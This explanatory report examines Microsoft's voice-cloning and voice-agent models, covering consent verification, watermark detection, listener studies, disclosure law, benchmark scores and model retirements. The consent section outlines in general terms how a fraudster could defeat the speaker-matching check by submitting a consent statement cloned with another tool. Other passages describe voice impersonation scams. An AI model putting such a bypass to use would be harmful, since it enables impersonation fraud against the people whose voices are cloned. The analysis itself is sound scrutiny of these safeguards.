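Microsoft's pages differ on how long the voice sample should be. The page most directly about uploading the sample is *Get a speaker profile ID for the personal voice*. Personal voice is the Azure feature that handles cloning.

| Page | Sample length |
|---|---|
| MAI-Voice-2.1 product page | 5 seconds |
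| MAI-Voice-2 model card and MAI-Voice-2-Flash catalogue entry | 5 to 60 seconds |
| Guide to creating a speaker profile | 5 to 90 seconds |
| Developers' documentation for the MAI voices | 10 to 120 seconds |
| Overview of personal voice | one minute |

The five-second figure on the product page is probably a minimum. No page lists a range specifically for the 2.1 models, but a clean recording of just under a minute fits all three published ranges. For MAI-Voice-2-Flash, Microsoft recommended natural, conversational speech with moderate energy.

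Approval covers only certain uses, and a phone agent may not be one of them. In a July 2025 version of its transparency note, Microsoft allowed personal voice only in applications where the customer defines what the voice can say and the voice "does not read user-generated or open-ended content". A language model that writes a new reply to every caller seems to break that rule, yet Microsoft promotes personal voice for this kind of agent in the October post. Microsoft may have widened the rule since 2025, or it may consider the rule met if the agent answers from a company's own documents. A company can describe the language model in its application so that the approval clearly covers it.

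### What the consent check can prove

When it launched MAI-Voice-2, Microsoft AI stated, "No unlicensed voice cloning is possible." The October product page similarly claims that guardrails ensure customers can use only authorized, consented voices.

The main technical check compares the consent statement with the voice sample. VentureBeat described it for an earlier Microsoft service: speaker verification software had to find that the two voices matched before the customer could start. Such software typically converts each recording into a list of numbers that describes the voice, here $a$ and $b$, and calculates how closely the lists point in the same direction:

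$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}.$$

The recordings pass if the result is above a chosen threshold. A low threshold lets through people who sound alike, such as siblings, while a high one rejects a genuine speaker who has a cold. Microsoft has not published its threshold or error rates.

The check stops a customer from pairing a celebrity interview with an employee's consent statement. But it establishes only that the two recordings contain the same voice, not whose voice it is. A fraudster could use another company's tool to clone the victim's voice, generate the consent statement in it and submit that with a real recording of the victim. The two recordings might well match. Microsoft accepts consent statements recorded in advance, and its instructions don't mention a test for synthetic speech.

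The April 2024 version of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Speech text to speech* requires customers whose apps let members of the public clone their own voices to have each speaker read a script that changes each time, and to block existing recordings. A stolen clip is useless because it won't match the new script. But customers have to build this protection themselves, so it depends on their honesty and competence.

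Under an exception in the 2025 transparency note, customers who used personal voice to dub videos through Azure's translation service did not have to send Microsoft a consent recording from each speaker. The note predates the MAI voices and may not apply to them.

The claim that "no unlicensed voice cloning is possible" is therefore too strong. Microsoft can fairly say that a stranger can't open an account and clone someone's voice the same day. An approved customer who is willing to lie has a better chance, but Microsoft would have their company name and application on file, and an account manager who has dealt with them.

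The application requirement for voice cloning also doesn't cover ready-made voices. Someone pretending to be a bank's fraud department could use one, since the voice has to be calm and believable but needn't be one the victim knows. At October prices, Microsoft's transcription and Flash speech for a thousand ten-minute calls cost about $160. The code of conduct forbids impersonation and unsolicited calls, but Microsoft can enforce it only by cutting off the customer after it learns of the abuse.

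### Watermarks and safety tests

A watermark is a pattern hidden in a recording that people can't hear but software can detect. *Personal Voice upgraded to v2.1 in Azure AI Speech* (Li, 2025) reports that Microsoft automatically adds one to speech made with personal voice, and that the company's detector found the watermark with an average accuracy above 99.7% after various kinds of audio editing.

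That test used an older model called Dragon. Developers clone voices with MAI-Voice-2 through the same personal voice system, so cloned speech from the October models may well carry the watermark too, but Microsoft doesn't mention one on their product page. It is less certain that ready-made voices carry it. Microsoft said in 2025 that customers could ask for a watermark on custom voices, which suggests that it didn't mark all synthetic speech by default.

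The 99.7% also doesn't measure how often the detector mistakes a real human voice for a synthetic one. Li describes a test on speech generated with personal voice, which shows how often the detector finds a watermark that is present. If the detector made that mistake once in a thousand calls, a bank that screened a million genuine calls would wrongly flag a thousand of them. Li also doesn't say whether the editing included sending the audio over a phone line.

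Someone who answers a suspicious call can't check it for the watermark. Under the 2025 transparency note, eligible customers had to ask Microsoft for access to the detector. The watermark also identifies which voice produced a recording, so it can help an investigator trace the recording afterwards.

Microsoft appears to have published neither a model card nor a safety test for the two October models. It has published cards for related models, including MAI-Voice-2 in June and MAI-Transcribe-2 in September. The MAI-Voice-2 card lists the consent steps but reports no test of whether they work. A useful test would report how many forged consent statements were accepted and how often the watermark was still detectable after a phone call.

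### How well people recognize a clone

Most people can't reliably detect a cloned voice by ear. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid found that listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time. They recognized an AI voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The Queen Mary University of London results are consistent with these findings.

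Those experiments did not use Microsoft's models, but in June the company said that MAI-Voice-2's speech was "indistinguishable from recordings of the same voice" in tests of speaker similarity. It also published clips that switch between a human and the model partway through. Such similarity would help an audiobook producer who needs to replace one sentence, but it could also make a forged voicemail convincing.

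In the summer of 2025, somebody used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio. According to a State Department cable, the impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, and left voicemails for at least two. Recordings of politicians are easy to find, and someone who receives a voicemail can't question the caller. Microsoft's code of conduct bans imitations of politicians and government officials even with their consent.

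The total damage is hard to measure. Victims of a convincing clone may never learn that the voice was synthetic, and others may blame AI for a call made by a skilled human impostor. Counts of reported cases can therefore be too low or too high.

Criminals can also choose from several tools. Caddy (2026) notes in *Taylor Swift is trying to protect her voice from AI* that cloning a voice now takes minutes. In March 2025, Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products and found that four, including Speechify's, had no technical means of ensuring that the speaker had consented. According to Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*, developers could submit a name and email address as proof of consent until 23 September 2026, but the speaker must now complete a consent challenge.

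### What a business must tell callers

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required disclosure since 2 August 2026. The provider of an AI system that talks to people must design it to inform them, by the start of the conversation, that they are dealing with AI. A company that builds an agent from Microsoft's models and runs it under its own name will usually count as its provider. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

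The law makes an exception where the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably attentive person. A business would be unwise to rely on this exception when using voices that half of Microsoft's listeners rated at least as human-like as real recordings. A sentence such as "Hello, I'm the automated assistant for Northern Parcels" at the start of the call is enough disclosure.

Two further duties in Article 50 matter here:

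- Providers of systems that generate speech must mark the output so that software can recognize it as artificial, as far as this is technically feasible. The duty covers ready-made voices as well as clones. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extra time for systems already on the market before August 2026, but the October models came out later, so they would benefit only if they counted as updates to an older system.
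- A business that uses a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. The definition includes audio that resembles an existing person and would falsely appear authentic, so an agent with the cloned voice of a known employee could qualify.

US federal law depends largely on who places the call. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls made with an "artificial or prerecorded voice". A company generally needs consent to make such a call to a mobile phone, and written consent if the call is marketing. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) confirmed that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2025 that trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the act, but this ruling may change little for synthetic voices because they are plainly "artificial".

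The company must also identify itself at the start of the message and give a phone number, and a marketing call must offer an automated way to refuse further calls. People who receive unlawful calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate. Ten thousand unlawful calls could cost the company $5 million or more.

None of these federal rules requires the caller to say that the voice is AI. The FCC proposed requiring this in August 2024, and a company planning outbound calls should check whether the proposal has taken effect. Some states do require disclosure. California requires an announcement when a prerecorded call uses an artificial voice, and Utah requires businesses to disclose that they are using AI when a consumer clearly asks.

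The consent rules don't cover a call centre that only answers calls, because its customers place the calls. Microsoft's contract fills much of this gap through a code of conduct that requires every Microsoft customer to disclose that a voice is synthetic, in every country, even if the voice is ready-made. The code also forbids using the technology to make financial, health or legal content seem more authoritative. A pharmacy's voice agent can probably say that a prescription is ready, but giving medical advice in a well-known doctor's voice would be hard to defend.

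### Whether Microsoft should restrict cloning

In September 2025, Microsoft withdrew the code for VibeVoice, a speech model that anyone could download, less than two weeks after release because people were using it in ways the company had not intended. Copies already downloaded kept working. Because MAI-Voice-2.1 is hosted, Microsoft can respond to misuse by closing an account or deleting a voice profile. OpenAI similarly limits cloning to eligible customers and requires a voice sample that matches the consent recording.

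The access restrictions also exclude people with good reasons to clone a voice. Someone who is losing their speech to motor neurone disease may want to keep their own voice, and Microsoft AI's June announcement listed speech impairments among the uses of MAI-Voice-2. But an individual or a small charity is unlikely to have a Microsoft account team. The 2025 list of approved uses for personal voice didn't include this use, though the list for the older, slower kind of custom voice did.

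Critics can also argue that the restriction mostly moves fraud elsewhere, since a criminal whom Microsoft turns away can try a less careful company or a downloaded model. This is a good reason to doubt that the restriction reduces fraud much overall. The case for removing it is weaker, because easy access to a cheap, fast and convincing model could still increase fraud.

Consent can be doubtful even when the recording of it is genuine. In its October post, Microsoft suggests giving an HR agent the voice of "a familiar HR partner or team lead". An employee may find it hard to refuse an employer's request, and the prescribed statement doesn't cover what the voice will be used for or what happens when the person leaves. Microsoft leaves those terms to the company and the speaker, who should settle them in writing before anyone records a sample.

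A live challenge, in which the speaker reads an unpredictable sentence during the application, would address some of these objections. Microsoft could then open cloning to individuals who want to copy only their own voices, while keeping the full review for companies that clone other people's voices. Fraudsters with fast cloning software might still pass, so Microsoft would also need to test for synthetic speech.

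## Microsoft's speech-to-speech models and other releases after October

Developers who bought the October models still had to write the program that connects them. On 18 November 2026, Microsoft made voice agents in Foundry Agent Service generally available, giving developers a hosted alternative that runs the whole conversation. In the same announcement, Microsoft introduced Microsoft Realtime Flash 1, a low-cost speech-to-speech model that could replace all three stages of the pipeline.

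### Voice agents in Foundry

The service grew out of Voice Live, which Microsoft opened to all customers a year earlier (Microsoft, 2025). A preview of the Foundry version followed in March, as Liao announced in *Public preview* (2026). Voice Live handles much of the work that the October models leave to the developer. Microsoft's documentation lists noise suppression, echo cancellation and turn detection, along with a choice of language models.

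The November release adds tools for running an agent after launch. An agent can search a company's documents, use its internal systems over a private network and answer calls through the company's existing phone system. Developers can also replay a conversation from the record that shows which stage delayed a reply, but only if the company has turned on transcript and audio capture. Without the audio, a developer can see that a reply was slow but may not be able to tell whether the caller had paused or started again. Microsoft does not list the phone network among the stages, so a company has to measure that delay separately.

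Microsoft calls these "speech-to-speech" agents because the caller speaks and hears speech. Many may still be three-stage pipelines, since Microsoft's *Azure Speech Voice Live* describes a combination of language models, transcription models and TTS models. A developer comparing the two designs would therefore need to check which models an agent uses rather than rely on the label.

It is unclear whether the service offers the MAI-Voice-2.1 voices. They would be a natural addition, since Microsoft added the older MAI-Voice-2-Flash to Voice Live in July and promised "more expressive voices" in its November announcement. A company that wants to use the Harper voice on its phone lines should first check whether the service's voice list includes the 2.1 version. It should also check each model's status, because a generally available service can include models still in preview.

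### Realtime Flash 1 and its benchmark score

Realtime Flash 1 is one of those preview models. Microsoft recommends it for customer support, appointment scheduling and routine service requests, and says it makes millions of calls a day affordable. It is in Voice Live's Lite price tier, which Microsoft used in 2025 for small models such as GPT-5-Nano. That year, Microsoft put OpenAI's full GPT-Realtime in the most expensive tier. The description of Realtime Flash 1 doesn't include a price per minute or a latency, both of which a developer would need to compare it with the October pipeline.

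Microsoft reports a score on τ³-Voice, a benchmark from Sierra, a company that makes customer service agents. In each test, a simulated customer phones the agent with a problem, such as a booking that needs changing. The agent has tools, a database and a written policy that it must follow. After the call, the benchmark checks mainly whether the agent left the database in the correct state, so an agent that refunds the wrong order fails even if it sounds pleasant.

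In Microsoft's internal test, Realtime Flash 1 scored 70.9 and OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2.1 scored 63.7, a lead of 7.2 points. The leads in the three subject areas average only 4.7 points, which looks like a mistake. It probably isn't, because the areas differ in size. The text benchmark from which τ³-Voice developed has 114 telecom tasks, 114 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. With those weights, the average is

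$$\frac{114 \times 16.6 + 114 \times 3.5 - 50 \times 6.0}{278} \approx 7.2.$$

The table converts the leads into tasks on that assumption.

| Area | Tasks | Lead over GPT-realtime-2.1 | Difference in tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 114 | +16.6 points | +19 |
| Retail | 114 | +3.5 points | +4 |
| Airline | 50 | −6.0 points | −3 |
| All | 278 | +7.2 points | +20 |

The overall scores also match whole numbers of tasks, 197 of 278 (70.9%) and 177 of 278 (63.7%), which suggests that Microsoft ran each task once per model. A voice agent may solve a task on one call and fail it on the next. If the two results were independent, the margin of error on the 7.2-point lead would be about 7.8 points. The true margin is probably smaller because both models ran the same tasks, but a second run could still produce a noticeably different gap.

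Nearly all of the lead comes from telecom, where the gap of 16.6 points is unlikely to be due to chance because the margin of error is at most 13 points. Across retail and airline together, Realtime Flash 1 solved only one more task out of 164. It solved three fewer airline tasks, a difference also too small to show that it is worse at them.

In telecom tasks, unlike the others, the caller has to do part of the work. In the text version, the agent guides a customer through steps on the customer's own phone, such as turning off airplane mode. Realtime Flash 1 may therefore suit technical support, but its advantage with orders and bookings is unproven. It also failed 29% of all tasks, so a company would need to check important changes and give callers a way to reach a person.

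The cheaper GPT-realtime-2.1-Mini scored 39.2 points less than Microsoft's model, or about 32%. This may be the more relevant comparison for a buyer with a small budget. Microsoft's written results don't include a pipeline built from the October models. They also omit GPT Live 1, a newer OpenAI model that Microsoft added to Foundry in the same announcement.

### Is MAI-Realtime-1 the same model?

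The site menu on Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) also lists MAI-Realtime-1, with the description "Natural speech-to-speech conversations". gen-ai.news' *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026* (2026) includes it among the models released on 17 November, one day before Microsoft introduced Realtime Flash 1.

They are probably two models. Elsewhere in the family, "Flash" marks a faster, cheaper version that Microsoft sells next to a standard one, as with MAI-Voice-2.1 and MAI-Code-2. Realtime Flash 1 also has "Microsoft" in its name where the other has "MAI", so it could be based on another company's model, like Microsoft's Decision-1.1. *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Microsoft built Decision-1.1 on Google's Gemma 4 and treats it separately from the MAI family.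 But names are weak evidence here, since gen-ai.news calls the Google-based model "MAI Decision 1.1".

In August, Enterprise DNA (2026) described an early version of MAI-Realtime as a hidden entry in Microsoft's MAI Playground that a small group of partners was testing. The model was full-duplex, so it could listen and speak at the same time. According to 钟 (2026), it had two voices, Victoria and Grant, and could detect the caller's language and switch languages during a conversation.

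Its 16 languages included Japanese and Arabic, which MAI-Voice-2.1 can't speak. It lacked nine that MAI-Voice-2.1 speaks, including Polish, Swedish and Thai. Microsoft may have changed these details before November, so they may not apply to Realtime Flash 1.

### One model or three

A speech-to-speech model receives audio directly, so it can use information that a transcript loses. For example, it can respond to the irritation in a caller's voice when they say "that's fine", whereas the language model in a pipeline would receive the same text from a satisfied customer. It can also match the tone of its reply to the conversation without a developer choosing a style tag.

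How much delay a speech-to-speech model could save depends on whether it is full-duplex. Microsoft's transcription and Flash voice models add about 0.28 seconds to a reply. A speech-to-speech model that takes turns could save at most that much, because it still has to wait for the caller to finish and then generate an answer. A full-duplex model could also avoid the fixed wait for silence. In the earlier example, with a 1.48-second delay, removing both delays would save 0.78 seconds and leave 0.7 for reasoning and the phone network. This is a best case, since a full-duplex model also needs some evidence that it is its turn to speak.

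The τ³-Voice result doesn't show whether pipelines or speech-to-speech models are better at completing tasks, because Microsoft compares Realtime Flash 1 only with other speech-to-speech models. One clear advantage of a pipeline is that its developer can use the strongest language model available, even one never trained on sound. A speech-to-speech model has to understand speech, reason and produce a voice within the time a caller will tolerate.

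OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, from September, describes a way around this limit. GPT-Live-1 handles the conversation and passes harder reasoning to other models. In Foundry, it can also pass tasks to agents that a company has already built. The conversation stays fluent while a stronger model works, but the requests that need the most thought once again require a handover between models. The developer also has to make sure that GPT-Live-1 doesn't promise a result before the other model has produced it.

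Cost is harder to compare without a price for Realtime Flash 1. Providers often charge for speech-to-speech models by the audio token. OpenAI has counted 10 tokens a second for the caller's speech and 20 for the agent's in its realtime models, so a ten-second question and a ten-second answer take 300 tokens, compared with about 75 as text. The difference grows over a call because the model has to process the earlier conversation again for each reply, although discounts for repeated input reduce the effect. A pipeline has a shorter history to process, but transcription and speech cost extra, about 16 cents in a ten-minute call with Microsoft's fast pair.

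The strongest reason to choose a pipeline is control. The developer can read the exact text the language model acted on, so if an agent sends a parcel to number 50 instead of 15, the developer can see whether the transcription or the language model made the mistake. A company can run a transcription model alongside a speech-to-speech model, but that transcript may correctly say "fifteen" even though the agent acted on "fifty". A pipeline also lets a program check a reply for forbidden promises before the caller hears any of it.

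Developers can also replace parts of a pipeline or add new ones. Decision-1.1 chooses quickly between fixed options and gives a confidence score, according to Dotson. A pipeline could use it to send simple requests to a cheap language model and uncertain ones to a person. A company can also switch from one MAI voice to another without changing its agent's reasoning.

A bank or pharmacy that has to explain its agent's decisions will usually be better off with a pipeline. Realtime Flash 1 is worth trying for appointment reminders or basic technical support, where natural conversation matters more and mistakes are easier to correct. A company choosing between the two designs should test them with the same tools and recorded requests, then compare how many tasks each completes, how long it pauses before replying and its total cost.

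### MAI-Transcribe-2.5

On 3 December, Microsoft released MAI-Transcribe-2.5, a batch transcription model for 65 languages, in public preview. Its average word error rate on the FLEURS test is 4.5%, compared with 5.2% for MAI-Transcribe-2. The two averages cover slightly different languages, and the newer average leaves out Serbian because some models write it in Cyrillic and others in Latin letters. Microsoft also reports 66% fewer errors in identifying who said which words in complex meetings.

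The announcement mentions no streaming version, so MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming remains in the October pipeline. A streaming version may follow, as one did within weeks of MAI-Transcribe-2 in September. It would be most useful to voice agents if it also accepted keyword hints. The new batch model accepts up to 10,000 terms, enough for a pharmacy's whole range of medicines, while the current streaming model accepts none.

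Developers can already replace the streaming model with MAI-Transcribe-2.5 by sending one short recording per request. It costs $0.10 an hour, so transcribing five minutes of the caller's speech costs less than one cent, compared with nine cents for ten minutes of streaming. With Flash as the voice, the two speech stages would cost about 7.6 cents a call, roughly half as much as with streaming. Without partial transcripts, the agent would need another way to recognize interruptions.

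The effect on delay is uncertain. Microsoft says the model transcribes an hour of audio in under six seconds. At that rate, a ten-second clip would take less than 0.02 seconds, but the time to upload it and start the job doesn't shrink with its length. Developers would need to time short clips to know whether the batch model can match the streaming model's 0.13 seconds.

### Which older voices are retiring

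OpenRouter lists a retirement date of 31 December 2026 for MAI-Voice-2-Flash. Its page for the standard MAI-Voice-2 had no retirement notice on 1 December.

OpenRouter gets MAI-Voice-2-Flash from a single provider, so the retirement may mean that Microsoft has decided to switch the model off. In that case, customers who use it directly on Azure would lose it too. Microsoft's catalogue entry dates from July, which is too early to settle this. Azure customers may want to check the retirement notices in their accounts before the end of December.

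The obvious replacement, MAI-Voice-2.1-Flash, costs the same and supports every language the older model does. Changing the model and voice names in a program may take minutes, but style tags need more care. The Harper voice's old styles included "regretful", but OpenRouter lists no moods for Harper in the 2.1 models. If the service ignores unknown styles, an agent that used to sound sorry could start apologizing in a neutral voice, with no error message.

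Companies with cloned voices should also confirm that their speaker profiles work with the new model and that the output still sounds like the same person. Audio files they have already generated will still play after the old model is retired, but a company that expects to add sentences to them later should generate those sentences before then.
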